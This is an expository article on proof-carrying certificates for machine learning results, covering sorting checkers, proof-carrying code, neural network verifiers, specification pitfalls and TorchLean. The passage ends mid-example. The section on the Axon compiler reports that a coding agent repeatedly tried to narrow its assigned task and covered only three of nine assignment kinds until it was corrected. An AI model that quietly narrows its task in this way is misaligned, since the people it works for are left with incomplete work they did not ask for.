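# Proof-carrying certificates in verified machine learning: returning a result together with a proof of its specification

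## A result delivered with a proof about it

A proof-carrying certificate is a computed result that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a precise requirement. In machine learning, the result is often a bound, such as a limit on how much a classifier's scores can change when its input changes slightly. The program that found the bound may be large, heavily optimised and full of bugs, but the recipient can check the proof without trusting that program. The idea is older than its use on neural networks, and sorting a list of numbers illustrates most of it.

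Suppose a program takes the list 5, 2, 9, 2 and returns 2, 2, 5, 9. The answer is right if it is in non-decreasing order and is a rearrangement of the input. One pass over the answer is enough to check the order. Namjoshi and Zuck point out in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* that checking the rearrangement from scratch is essentially as difficult as sorting, so their sorting program also returns the permutation $\pi$ that it used. Here $\pi$ is 2, 4, 1, 3, because the first element of the output came from position 2 of the input, the second from position 4, and so on.

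A short program can now check everything in time proportional to the length of the list. It confirms that neighbours in the output are in order. Then it goes through $\pi$ and confirms, for each $i$, that $\pi(i)$ is a real position in the input, that the input element at that position equals the $i$-th output element, and that the position has not come up before, which it tracks with an array of marks. A buggy sorter might return 2, 5, 5, 9 with the permutation 2, 1, 1, 3. That list is in order, and every element matches the input at the position $\pi$ gives, so the checker detects the error only because the marks show that position 1 was used twice. Namjoshi and Zuck's checker takes fourteen lines of pseudocode, and they verified it formally. It works for any sorting algorithm because it depends only on the definition of sorting.

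In this example, the requirement that the output be in order and a rearrangement of the input is the *specification*. A specification is a precise statement, written as a logical predicate, of what a result must satisfy. The sorter is the *producer*. The *certificate* is the data the producer returns to answer the question or make the answer easy to check, here the sorted list and $\pi$. The short program is the *checker*, and its output, a bare accept or reject, is a *verdict*.

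Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output, $w$ for the extra data and $\psi(x,y)$ for the specification. The checker is *sound* if

$$\text{for all } x, y, w:\quad \text{the checker accepts } (x,y,w) \;\Rightarrow\; \psi(x,y).$$

A proof of that line is a *soundness theorem*. It covers every $w$, including garbage and data crafted to fool the checker, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the producer's honesty. The theorem doesn't restrict rejections, so a checker that rejects everything is still sound.

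*Completeness* rules out that degenerate case. Namjoshi and Zuck require only that some acceptable $w$ exists for every correct pair $(x,y)$. Someone building a system also wants the method to find a certificate that the checker accepts whenever a result can meet the specification, and "completeness" has this stronger meaning from here on. The two requirements differ, for example, when the claim is that a program halts. The number of steps the program takes is a certificate, because a checker can run it for that long and see whether it stops, but no algorithm can compute that number for every program that halts and also recognise the programs that never do. When a method is incomplete, its failure to certify a claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

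### Two meanings of "certificate"

The literature uses "certificate" both for the data and for the proof. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011), in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, treat "certificate" and "witness" as synonyms for the data that accompanies an output. For Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, a certificate is a formal object that includes proofs and is valid only if a proof assistant accepts it. In research on control systems, Giacobbe (2025), in *Neural certificates*, uses the term for a neural network trained to represent the argument that a system is correct, which symbolic methods must then validate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) uses "proof" for learned functions of this sort.

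So "it comes with a certificate" might mean a list of integers, a theorem, or a second neural network that nobody has checked yet. People also use "formally verified" in many different senses, as Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Below, *certificate* always means the data. A certificate paired with a proof that it satisfies its specification is a *proof-carrying certificate*, or *bundle* for short. The sorted list and $\pi$ are therefore a certificate but not yet a bundle, although a sound checker's acceptance provides most of what is needed to make them one.

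### Proof assistants and types that demand proofs

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and a machine checks the proofs. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two widely used ones. Most of the code in such a system, including libraries, search procedures and an editor interface, is there for convenience. In Lean and Rocq, a much smaller part called the *kernel* checks every proof step against the rules of the logic. Nothing counts as a theorem until the kernel has accepted its proof, whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote it. A bug in the search procedure can waste the user's time, but it can't turn a false statement into a theorem unless the kernel has a bug too.

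The *trusted base* of a guarantee is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. It includes the kernel but not the producer. It also includes the specification, because the kernel checks the proof only against the statement as written. If the specification's author forgot to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, a "sorter" that always returns the empty list will pass with a valid proof.

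The kernels of Lean and Rocq check proofs by checking types. In ordinary programming languages, types specify what kind of data a function accepts, so text can't be passed to a function that expects an integer. In these proof assistants, a mathematical statement is also a type, and its values are proofs of the statement. A type can therefore require a proof as one of its components. For a function $f$ and a set $B$ of inputs, an upper bound with a proof that it is valid is a pair $(u, p)$, where $u$ is a number and $p$ is a proof that $f(x) \le u$ for every $x$ in $B$. The statement that $p$ must prove depends on $u$, so changing $u$ from 7 to 6 requires a new proof. A program whose declared output has this type can't return $u$ alone.

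A Lean user can assume what should have been proved, by declaring a new axiom or leaving a placeholder for the proof, and the pair will still pass the type check. Koomullil's definition of validity therefore requires both that the kernel accept the object and that the list of axioms behind it contain only Lean's three standard ones and assumptions that the author has declared by name. Results imported from outside are a common source of such assumptions. Vehicle, a language for writing specifications of neural networks, passes the specifications to external solvers, and *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) acknowledges that the proof assistant's core does not check their results. Anything a user then proves about the larger system depends on Vehicle and the solvers being right.

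### Where the pattern came from

Manuel Blum and co-authors began publishing on program checkers in 1988. They asked whether a particular output is correct, rather than whether the program is correct on all inputs. A checker in their sense is an efficient, usually randomised program that accepts or rejects one result with high confidence but not certainty, and it must run asymptotically faster than the program it checks. In *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, Wasserman and Blum later argued for building such checkers into working software, partly as a debugging aid. These checkers output only a verdict, without a proof.

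Gregory Sullivan and Gerald Masson developed a similar method to deal with hardware faults, such as a bit flipped by radiation during a computation. In the scheme Masson describes in *Transient Faults in Computer Systems*, a first program solves a problem and leaves behind a "certification trail", and a second program uses the trail to solve the problem again with less computation. Given any trail, even a corrupted one, the second program must return either a correct answer or an error, which is the soundness condition again. One of their examples is the convex hull, the smallest convex polygon around a set of points in the plane. For each point the first program discards, the trail records three input points whose triangle contains it. The second program accepts any such triangle, even if the first program should have produced a different one. Finding the hull takes time proportional to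 $n \log n$, and checking it takes time proportional to $n$.

Certifying algorithms made this a design principle. Kurt Mehlhorn dates its adoption to 1995, when he and Stefan Näher applied it across LEDA, a large library of data structures and algorithms, because bugs could go unnoticed unless something checked each answer. The term "certifying algorithm" followed in 2003. In the slides *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn asks that the step from "the witness is valid" to "the answer is correct" have an elementary proof, so designers must also consider how easy the soundness theorem is to prove. The proof isn't elementary for every reader, though. A program certifies that a graph cannot be drawn in the plane without crossings by exhibiting one of two forbidden graphs inside it, and Namjoshi and Zuck remark that this may not convince a reader who doesn't know Kuratowski's theorem.

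Proof-carrying code is code sent together with a proof that it obeys a safety policy. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) uses it to let an operating-system kernel (unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel) run machine code from untrusted sources. The operating system publishes the policy, and the code's producer supplies the proof. The operating system then works out from the code itself the logical statement that the code is safe, and checks that the proof proves that statement. If someone alters the code, the statement will usually change and the old proof won't fit. If someone alters both the code and the proof and the check still passes, the altered code is safe too.

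Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, small routines that decide which network packets a program gets to see. Each proof was checked only once, which took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. The filters then ran without safety checks, about ten times faster than interpreted filters that did the same job. The proof checker was a type checker of about five pages of C. Finding the proofs was harder. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds per filter unless it got stuck and a programmer had to supply some facts of arithmetic.

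Proof-carrying code is packaged the same way as a bundle, but its proof covers every run of the code, while a bundle's proof is about one result.

Logic solvers added a way to certify that something does *not* exist. A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. If one does, that assignment is the certificate. If none does, many solvers provide a log of their inference steps, often in the DRAT format, which a separate program can check step by step. There is no known guarantee that these logs stay short, and a guarantee of polynomial length would imply NP = coNP, a famous open question. Still, the logs let people rely on negative answers from highly optimised solvers that no one has verified.

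Namjoshi and Zuck's comparison from compilers suggests that producing certificates can take far less effort than proving a program correct. Proving a 1,000-line transformation in the LLVM compiler system correct once and for all took about 10,000 lines of proof script and more than a person-year. Making a 1,000-line implementation of the same kind of transformation emit a checkable certificate on each run took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. However, each certificate covers only the run that produced it, and it may fail to check.

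The term "certifiable machine learning" is recent. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, *Communications of the ACM*, January 2026) defines it as the setting in which AI systems produce, besides their results, verifiable certificates that the results can be trusted. This definition is broad, and "trusted" has to become a specification before anyone can prove anything. Namjoshi and Zuck list how to certify models whose task has no precise specification as an open question. The worry is fair, because nobody has a predicate for "this picture shows a cat". People can write narrower specifications about the network as a mathematical function.

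### Networks, boxes and margins

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers, with no loops. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights $W_k$, adds a vector of biases $b_k$, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry:

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(t, 0).$$

The last layer usually omits the ReLU and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The function these equations define is the *semantics* of the model. A real machine rounds numbers as it computes, so its results differ slightly from those of this function.

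A *box* is the set of all inputs $x$ whose coordinates each lie between a given lower and upper limit. To check whether small changes to an image can alter its label, one takes a box around the image that lets each pixel vary a little. The *margin* between classes A and B is the network's score for A minus its score for B. If the margin between A and every other class is positive throughout the box, the network assigns class A to every input in the box.

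Take two inputs with $x_1$ between 0.8 and 1.0 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, two hidden units, and two scores:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad s_A = 2h_1, \quad s_B = h_2 + 0.4.$$

On this box, $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0.5, so $h_1$ is at least 0.5, $h_2$ is 0, and the margin $2h_1 - h_2 - 0.4$ is at least 0.6. The number 0.6 is a certificate, and its specification is "for every $x$ in the box, $s_A - s_B \ge 0.6$". Adding the argument above, written out for a proof assistant, would make it a bundle. *Verification and Certificates*, part of the documentation of TorchLean, a Lean library for neural networks, prescribes much the same routine: name the mathematical object, obtain a concrete artifact from any convenient tool, check the artifact against the object, and state which theorem or assumption connects the check to the claim.

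Unlike the sorting specification, this one covers infinitely many inputs. No checker can try them all, and large margins at a million sampled points prove nothing about the points in between. Refuting such a claim is easier because one counterexample is enough. If both inputs range over 0 to 1, for example, the point $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ has a margin of −1.4, so the claim is false. Proving a claim gets harder as the box grows, because more of the ReLUs can be zero at some points in the box and positive at others. In the small box, neither of the two ReLUs switches between these cases, so the network is a linear function plus a constant. With $n$ ReLUs that can switch, there can be up to $2^n$ combinations to rule out.

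## How a bundled proof differs from checking results afterwards

Suppose an engineer wants to rely on a classifier predicting the same class for every input in a given box. The engineer could test random points or run a *verifier*, a program that takes a network and a specification and reports that the specification holds, that it fails, or that the program couldn't decide. Some verifiers also output evidence for a separate checker, which may or may not have a soundness theorem. The engineer could also ask for the result bundled with a proof of its specification. The table compares these five arrangements when the result is favourable.

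| Arrangement | What the engineer knows | What the engineer must trust | Who checks, and when | If nobody looks at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | The class was the same at the sampled points | That violations are common enough for the samples to hit one | The tester, before use | A network that failed the test can go into use |
| A verifier's bare answer | The verifier reported that the claim holds | The whole verifier, with its libraries and external solvers | Nobody, unless another tool happens to find a counterexample | A network that the verifier refuted can go into use |
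| A checker's verdict | The checker accepted the verifier's evidence | The checker's code, and an argument on paper that acceptance implies the claim | Whoever runs the checker, after each run of the verifier | A rejected result can go into use |
| A verdict from a checker with a soundness theorem | The claim is true if the checker really accepted | The specification, the proof assistant, and the compiler and machine that ran the checker | The proof assistant checks the theorem once, and someone runs the checker on each result | A rejected result can still go into use |
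| A bundle | The claim has a proof | The specification, the kernel and any declared assumptions, plus the compiler if the check ran as compiled code | The proof assistant, when someone builds the bundle and again whenever a recipient wants | Code that demands the proof won't accept the result without it |

### Sampling, and answers without evidence

If violations fill a fraction $p$ of the box, then $n$ independent uniform samples miss all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1000$ this is

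$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37,$$

so a network that gets one input in a thousand wrong passes the test more than a third of the time. Three thousand samples bring the figure down to about 5%. But violations can be much rarer than that, especially when a box has many dimensions. If the class changes only when ten particular pixels are all in the brightest tenth of their ranges, violations fill one ten-billionth of the box, and a million samples will almost certainly miss them.

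Adversarial attacks use a more directed search, starting from a point in the box and repeatedly adjusting it to move the scores towards a wrong class. To defeat such attacks, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near the corners of boxes, while training away the other counterexamples that attacks found. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that survived both an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks. In one network, whose boxes were 1 unit wide, changing each coordinate of a planted point by about 0.00026 was on average enough to restore the right class. A strong attack can therefore miss counterexamples, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist. Because these networks are artificial, they don't show how often ordinary networks have such points.

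Verifiers analyse the whole box, so in principle they don't have this problem. But when Zhou and colleagues ran four well-known verifiers on the planted counterexamples, three reported that false claims held. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a library that treated every average-pooling layer as if its window moved by exactly its own width. For networks where this wasn't true, the library computed wrong bounds without any warning, a bug its developers have since fixed. Because the two tools shared this bug, agreement between them was very weak evidence that a claim held. The third was the 2023 version of Marabou. Its developers suspect a problem in how it worked with an external optimisation solver, but nobody has confirmed the cause. The same version had reported success on every instance of one benchmark in that year's verification competition, and that result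 turned out to be unsound.

The competition has grown stricter since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. The organisers generally don't know the right answers, so when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. The organisers counted incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, against 3,164 instances solved, while NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. Agate, an early-stage tool, had 955, but the organisers credited it with no counterexamples, so many of these may be violations it reported without evidence.

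The winner's record is good, but under these rules a false "holds" is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample, and most of the counterexamples planted in *SoundnessBench* were not found by any tool. Ladner and colleagues list proofs for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition.

### What a checker and its theorem add

A verifier can support a reported violation with a counterexample, but when it reports that a property holds, it has to output a proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) represents this proof as a tree of cases and provides a checker for it. The checker confirms that the root of the tree states the right problem and then works through the branches, mostly by adding up multiples of known equations. If rounding errors have made the proof invalid, the check fails and the user gets a warning, even if the claim is true. The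 verifier's numerical errors can therefore reduce completeness but not soundness.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) sets two conditions for proof checking to be worthwhile: the checker should be significantly simpler than the verifier, and its acceptance should provide strong guarantees. The 2022 checker meets the first condition, and its designers proposed that users trust it. But it was written in C++, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues point out in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) that users therefore can't be sure of its floating-point precision or that it is free of bugs. They rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language and prover, which let them prove properties of the code and the mathematics behind it, including the Farkas lemma, a result about when a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

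The new checker still outputs accept or reject. The theorem takes the checker's source code off the list of things the engineer has to trust and puts the prover and the specification there instead. It doesn't guarantee that anyone ran the checker on the result in question. TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* separates three facts that people easily run together:

1. A checker accepted a certificate.
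2. A soundness theorem, with its hypotheses satisfied, connects acceptance to the claim.
3. Lean has kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted.

An "accepted" line in a log file is evidence only for the first fact. A Lean proof of the claim needs the second and third. None of these facts shows that the program that produced the certificate is correct.

### Is a bundle only an earlier check?

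Once a checker and its soundness theorem exist in a proof assistant, turning them into a bundle takes a few lines of code. A wrapper runs the producer and then the checker. If the checker accepts, the wrapper applies the soundness theorem to that fact and returns the certificate with the resulting proof. Otherwise, it returns an error.

TorchLean's *Verification*, a guide to the library's tools, has an example small enough to follow by hand. A network takes one input $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and computes two scores, $2x$ and $x + 0.4$. The first score is at least 1.8 and the second is at most 1.5, so the margin is at least 0.3. The certificate is the number 0.3. A checker can recompute the two limits, subtract, and confirm that the difference is at least as large as the certificate. The wrapper then returns 0.3 with a proof that the margin is at least 0.3 for every $x$ in the range. (The true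 minimum is 0.5. This checker would reject 0.5 because it bounds the two scores separately.)

One could fairly object that a bundled proof is the same check, presented more conveniently. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* uses the same construction to show how strong the checker alone is. If an unverified compiler is followed by a checker that has a soundness theorem, and the combination returns an error whenever the checker rejects, then the combination is a verified compiler in the same sense as one proved correct directly, because any code it outputs preserves the meaning of the source program.

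The objection is right about the mathematics, because bundling a proof with the claim that the margin is at least 0.3 doesn't make the claim any truer. It is also partly right about trust. Lean erases proofs when it compiles a program, so if the wrapper runs as compiled code, the guarantee depends on the compiler having translated the checker correctly. LeanCert, a Lean package that turns accepted certificates into theorems, runs the check as compiled code by default, which adds Lean's compiler and runtime to the trusted base. Users can instead have the kernel evaluate the check, in which case they trust only the kernel.

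A bundled proof changes what a caller can do with the result. With an ordinary checker, every caller has to remember to run it and act on the verdict, and a caller that ignores an error flag can use a rejected bound. If a function requires a bundle, a program that passes it a bare number won't compile. Rinard (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, describes a compiler that works this way. Axon's optimisation passes are unverified, and the compiler's correctness proof can't be completed unless the calling code checks their output before using it.

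The type also fixes which network and which box the result is about. If someone retrains the network, an earlier "accept" looks the same as before, but an earlier proof is about the old weights, so it doesn't prove the statement the caller now needs. This works only if the statement includes the weights.

A bundled proof can also serve as a lemma. The proof about the margin implies in one step that the example network picks the first class whenever its input is within 0.1 of 1, and a proof about the surrounding system can use that fact. A bare "accept" from a checker can't be used this way. Someone would first have to prove inside the proof assistant that the checker accepted and then apply the soundness theorem, which would produce the same proof that the bundle contains.

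Both advantages apply only inside the proof assistant. If a controller written in C++ reads a bound of 0.3 from a file, no type system stops it from using a bound that was never proved. Its developers have to arrange for the file to be rechecked, so for them the objection is correct.

### Proving the algorithm once

All of these arrangements deal with results one at a time and leave the producer unproved. The alternative is to prove that the producer is correct on every input, which makes certificates and run-time checks unnecessary. A mature neural network verifier is a complex library that runs on several platforms, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* judges that verifying one directly would be close to infeasible.

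Proving the underlying method sound is more realistic. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which automatically proves that a method for certifying networks is sound for any architecture. It replaces the concrete network with a symbolic one that represents all networks, so standard logic solvers can handle the problem. However, a proof about a method doesn't cover code that departs from it, and the pooling error was the kind of mistake people make when writing the code.

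Compiler research has the best figures on effort. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* compares over a person-year for a full proof with three person-weeks for certificates, but the figures come from two projects with different people. Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, controlled for this by having the same coding agent build three optimisations for Axon using both approaches.

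| Optimisation | Agent's working time, with certificates | Agent's working time, with a full proof | Lines of proof added for the full proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unreachable code | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 4,348 |
| The same, plus removing unused assignments | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 8,158 |
| Replacing variables with known constants | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 6,131 |

The full proofs took 8 to 20 times as long as the certificate versions, which needed no new proof. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of certificates, because Axon already had a verified checker. Including the work of adapting that checker to the new optimisations lowers the ratio to about 4, and even that leaves out the work of building the checker. Axon's has about 1,000 lines of code and more than 4,500 lines of proof, roughly as much proof as the simplest of the three fully proved optimisations needed.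 For a single small algorithm, then, a full proof may take no more work than certificates plus a new verified checker. Certificates take less work when several producers share one checker, or when a producer keeps changing.

The need for a proof also affected the programs. The agent picked slower algorithms because they were easier to reason about, and it repeatedly tried to narrow the task. Its first proved version of the unused-assignment optimisation handled only three of the nine kinds of assignment, and Rinard had to tell it to cover the rest. On the benchmark program that takes longest to compile, the proved version of the constants optimisation took nearly ten times as long as the unproved version, even including the time the unproved version spent generating and checking a certificate. On some short programs the proved version was faster, because the unproved version's check is slow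 relative to the optimisation, taking about 100 times as long in one case.

With certificates, a compiler can safely use an algorithm that is sometimes wrong. An early Axon optimisation assumed that if a loop assigns a constant to a variable, the variable has that value throughout the loop. This fails when a loop assigns several different constants to the same variable. Nobody could have proved the algorithm correct, but the checker rejected its incorrect results, so the compiler could safely use the correct ones.

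The drawback is that a checker sometimes rejects a certificate. Axon's checker at first rejected some valid ones because it couldn't handle comparisons with a constant on the left-hand side. When Axon's checker rejects an optimisation, Axon discards it and outputs slower code. Axon has no such fallback for the steps that turn source code into machine code, so the agent proved those steps correct once and for all, including a theorem that they always produce output for a well-formed program. Someone who certifies neural networks likewise needs to know whether there is a safe fallback, such as handing over to a simpler controller, when no certificate arrives.

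### Choosing an arrangement

Testing is worth doing even when a result comes with a proof. In Axon, tests revealed that the compiler was using a register that macOS reserves. Rinard thinks a proof could easily have missed this, because the formal model described the hardware but not the operating system. Similarly, one can run a deployed network on points from the box and compare its scores with the certified bounds. A score outside those bounds means that the proof is about a different function from the one in use.

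A verifier's answer without a proof is good enough when a mistake would only waste time, such as when a researcher compares training methods or decides which of fifty networks to examine more closely. A second verifier adds confidence only to the extent that it doesn't share code with the first.

A plain check, with no theorem and no bundle, is enough when the checker is short enough to read in full, like the fourteen-line one for sorting, and the result enters the system at one place, where the program stops if the check rejects it. A plain check also suits claims that a specification fails, since checking those means running the network once. Near the decision boundary, though, rounding decides the outcome of that check. The 2026 competition doesn't penalise a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, but it doesn't let such a counterexample overturn another tool's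 "holds" result.

A soundness theorem is worth proving when one checker handles many results, or when its arithmetic is too intricate to trust from reading the code. The theorem is usually enough when every recipient is an ordinary program outside the proof assistant, because a bundle would give those programs little more. If the results feed further proofs, or if several people or coding agents write code that uses them, a bundle is worth the few extra lines because it guards against someone forgetting the check.

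A full proof of the producer makes sense for a simple, settled algorithm that either must always return an answer or runs so often that checking each result would be too slow. Rinard advises using certificates while a design is still changing and considering a full proof once it has stabilised. During Axon's development, the agent proposed a new rule for allocating registers that made some compiled programs up to 1.85 times faster. Changing the code took a few minutes, and nobody had to change a proof because the checker covered the new rule too.

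## Writing the specification

A proof assistant checks only the statement as written, so a valid proof may be about the wrong network or leave out half the inputs. Specifying a result about a neural network requires five decisions, and their order matters because the earlier ones determine what the later ones mean.

1. Name the exact model: the architecture, every weight, and any preprocessing that counts as part of it.
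2. Name the inputs that the claim covers, in the units that this model takes.
3. State the property that the output must have on all of those inputs.
4. Choose the arithmetic: either the model is a function on real numbers, or it is a computation that rounds.
5. List the assumptions that connect this mathematical object to the program that will run.

Suppose a program turns each pixel value $p$ into $(p - 0.5)/0.5$ before passing it to the network. A tolerance of 0.1 lets a pixel change by 0.1, a tenth of its range, if the model includes this step, but by only 0.05 if the model starts after it.

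### A robustness specification in full

Take a classifier for images whose $n$ pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Let $f_\theta$ be the function that a named architecture with weights $\theta$ defines on real numbers, $x_0$ an image, $c$ the class that the network gives it, and $\varepsilon$ the most that any pixel may change. The claim that no such change alters the class is

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{R}^n:\quad \Bigl(\max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \;\wedge\; \forall i,\ 0 \le x_i \le 1\Bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall j \ne c,\ \ f_\theta(x)_c - f_\theta(x)_j > 0.$$

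*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses essentially this definition. Small changes to the definition change the claim. Without the limits on $x_i$, the claim also covers "images" with negative pixel values and may fail because of one of them. With $\ge$ in place of $>$, a tie counts as safe, and the network's answer then depends on how the program breaks ties.

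Because $c$ is the network's own answer, the formula can hold around an image that the network misclassifies. A network that always answers "cat" satisfies the formula everywhere. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) therefore reports two figures for a method that assumes real arithmetic. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the method certified 46.1% of the test images, but only 36.0% were both certified and correctly classified.

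The measure of distance matters as much as the size of the limit. Murray limits the Euclidean distance between images. For images of 784 pixels, a Euclidean limit of 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3 if the others stay the same, or all of them to change by about 0.011 each. A per-pixel limit of 0.1 allows every pixel to change by 0.1. Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids, so 0.3 and 0.1 can't be compared directly.

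*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* defines a network as robust if moving the input by at most $\varepsilon$ moves the output by at most $\delta$. This definition doesn't mention classes, which suits a controller whose output is a number. But if a classifier's top two scores are 1.00 and 0.99, changing each by 0.1 can swap their order. If $\delta$ limits each score separately, it must be less than half the margin between the top two scores to guarantee that the class stays the same.

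### Statements that are true and useless

An *enclosure* claim is that a network's output stays between two computed limits for every input in a region. A program that always returned the range from minus infinity to plus infinity, with a one-line proof, would be sound for every network. An enclosure claim therefore needs a second condition that this range fails, such as a positive margin, meaning that the lower limit for the predicted class exceeds the upper limit for every other class.

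A statement can also be empty because its conditions never hold, a problem called *vacuity*. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to work published in 2001 on model checking, the automatic checking of designs against logical formulas. Commercial model checkers now routinely look for vacuity. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives a minimal example in Lean, a theorem about an integer $x$ that assumes both $x < 0$ and $x > 0$, from which any conclusion follows. The same problem arises in neural network verification if someone swaps the lower and upper limits of one pixel in a box of inputs. The box then contains no inputs, so every claim about the inputs in it is true. An easy remedy is to also prove that some named input, such as $x_0$, lies in the region.

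Even published reference specifications are often vacuous. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an audit of a benchmark for verified programs in Lean and lists 80 entries with faulty reference specifications, many of them vacuous. One specification should have required the result to be a divisor, but instead it applied its other requirements only if the result was a divisor, so a program that returned 0 satisfied it. In another, missing brackets produced contradictory conditions, so every program passed.

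Automatic checks can catch some theorems whose hypotheses contradict each other. One approach is to try to prove the contradiction directly. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes another, which replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary new proposition and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the original conclusion, and the hypotheses are probably contradictory. A theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals prompted this check. A translation of its formal statement back into ordinary mathematics had passed as faithful, although two of the hypotheses could not both hold. The check can still miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use.

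TorchLean prevents one kind of empty statement by fixing in advance what the statement must be. Each of its tensor operations comes with a *backward pass*, the code that computes gradients. A certificate for that code should prove that it computes the true derivative (more exactly, the adjoint of the derivative), but Lean's kernel would also accept the theorem "backward = backward". TorchLean's registration command, `op_cert`, therefore accepts a certificate only if its statement is the prescribed one, with the operation's own forward and backward code filled in. This works because every operation has the same kind of specification, whereas a one-off claim about a controller has no template to compare against.

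### The model analysed and the model run

A developer typically trains a network in PyTorch, a Python library, and exports it to a file format such as ONNX for a verifier to read. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the exported network can differ from the original. Tracing exporters record the operations of a single run, so if the model branches on its input, the file may contain only the branch taken in that run. ONNX operators also have versions, so the meaning of a file depends on the version each tool assumes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX files also lack the implementation detail needed to verify the floating-point computation.

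Other mismatches arise in ordinary code:

- **Padding.** An image filter needs values beyond the edge of the image. One program may use zeros there, while another repeats the nearest pixel.
- **Masks.** A language model uses a mask to keep later words from influencing earlier predictions. With a wrong mask, they do.
- **Preprocessing.** The deployed program may scale or crop images differently from the code that prepared the verifier's inputs.
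- **Axes.** A program should add one bias per class to a table of scores. If the table has as many examples as classes, adding the biases along the wrong axis raises no error.

In all of these cases the program runs and its output looks plausible. A verifier may also produce a valid certificate, but the certificate applies to a function that nobody is using.

TorchLean's remedy is to make one computation graph serve every purpose. Each node of the graph is an operation with a name and a mathematical definition, and each value has one defining node. Working through the nodes in order gives the graph $G$ a definite meaning, written

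$$[\![G]\!]_\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the number system. With $\alpha = \mathbb{R}$ this is the function that theorems are about. With a model of 32-bit floating-point numbers it is a computation that rounds, and with intervals it is a calculation of bounds. Training, execution and verification all refer to the same $G$, so they can't silently disagree about padding or masks, because those are part of the definitions. According to TorchLean's *Proof Systems Beyond Bounds*, the translation from this graph to the one that executes provably preserves meaning for the operations it supports.

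The guarantee is weaker where TorchLean relies on other software. On a GPU, external code computes the results. Tests can support the assumption that this code agrees with the graph, but no theorem proves it. For models that come from Python, TorchLean checks the structure and types of the imported graph, but doesn't prove that the graph matches the Python program. TorchLean's *PyTorch Round-Trip* describes an importer for trained weights that checks the name, order and shape of each block, so it rejects a 2 × 8 matrix where the model needs an 8 × 2 one. However, a transposed 8 × 8 matrix would pass because its shape is unchanged. Comparing the outputs of the original and imported models on a few inputs should catch such an error.

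### From the network to the system around it

Few people care about a network's outputs for their own sake. They want to know that a car stays on the road, and the network is one part of the car. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, write the whole system as $s(u \circ f \circ e)$. Here $f$ is the network, $e$ turns meaningful quantities such as metres into the numbers that $f$ takes, $u$ turns its outputs back, and $s$ is the surrounding program. A proof that the system has a property $\Psi$ then splits into three:

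$$\Xi(f), \qquad \forall g:\ \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e), \qquad \forall h:\ \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h)).$$

Specialised solvers are good at proving properties of the bare network, such as $\Xi$. Proof assistants are good at deriving $\Psi$ from $\Phi$, a property of the controller in meaningful units. Neither tool is well suited to getting from $\Xi$ to $\Phi$, and Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for this the *embedding gap*.

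Their example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. $\Psi$ is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per unit of time and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. It follows if the controller $h$ satisfies $\Phi$: whenever the current reading $a$ and the previous reading $b$ are both within 3.25 metres of the centre,

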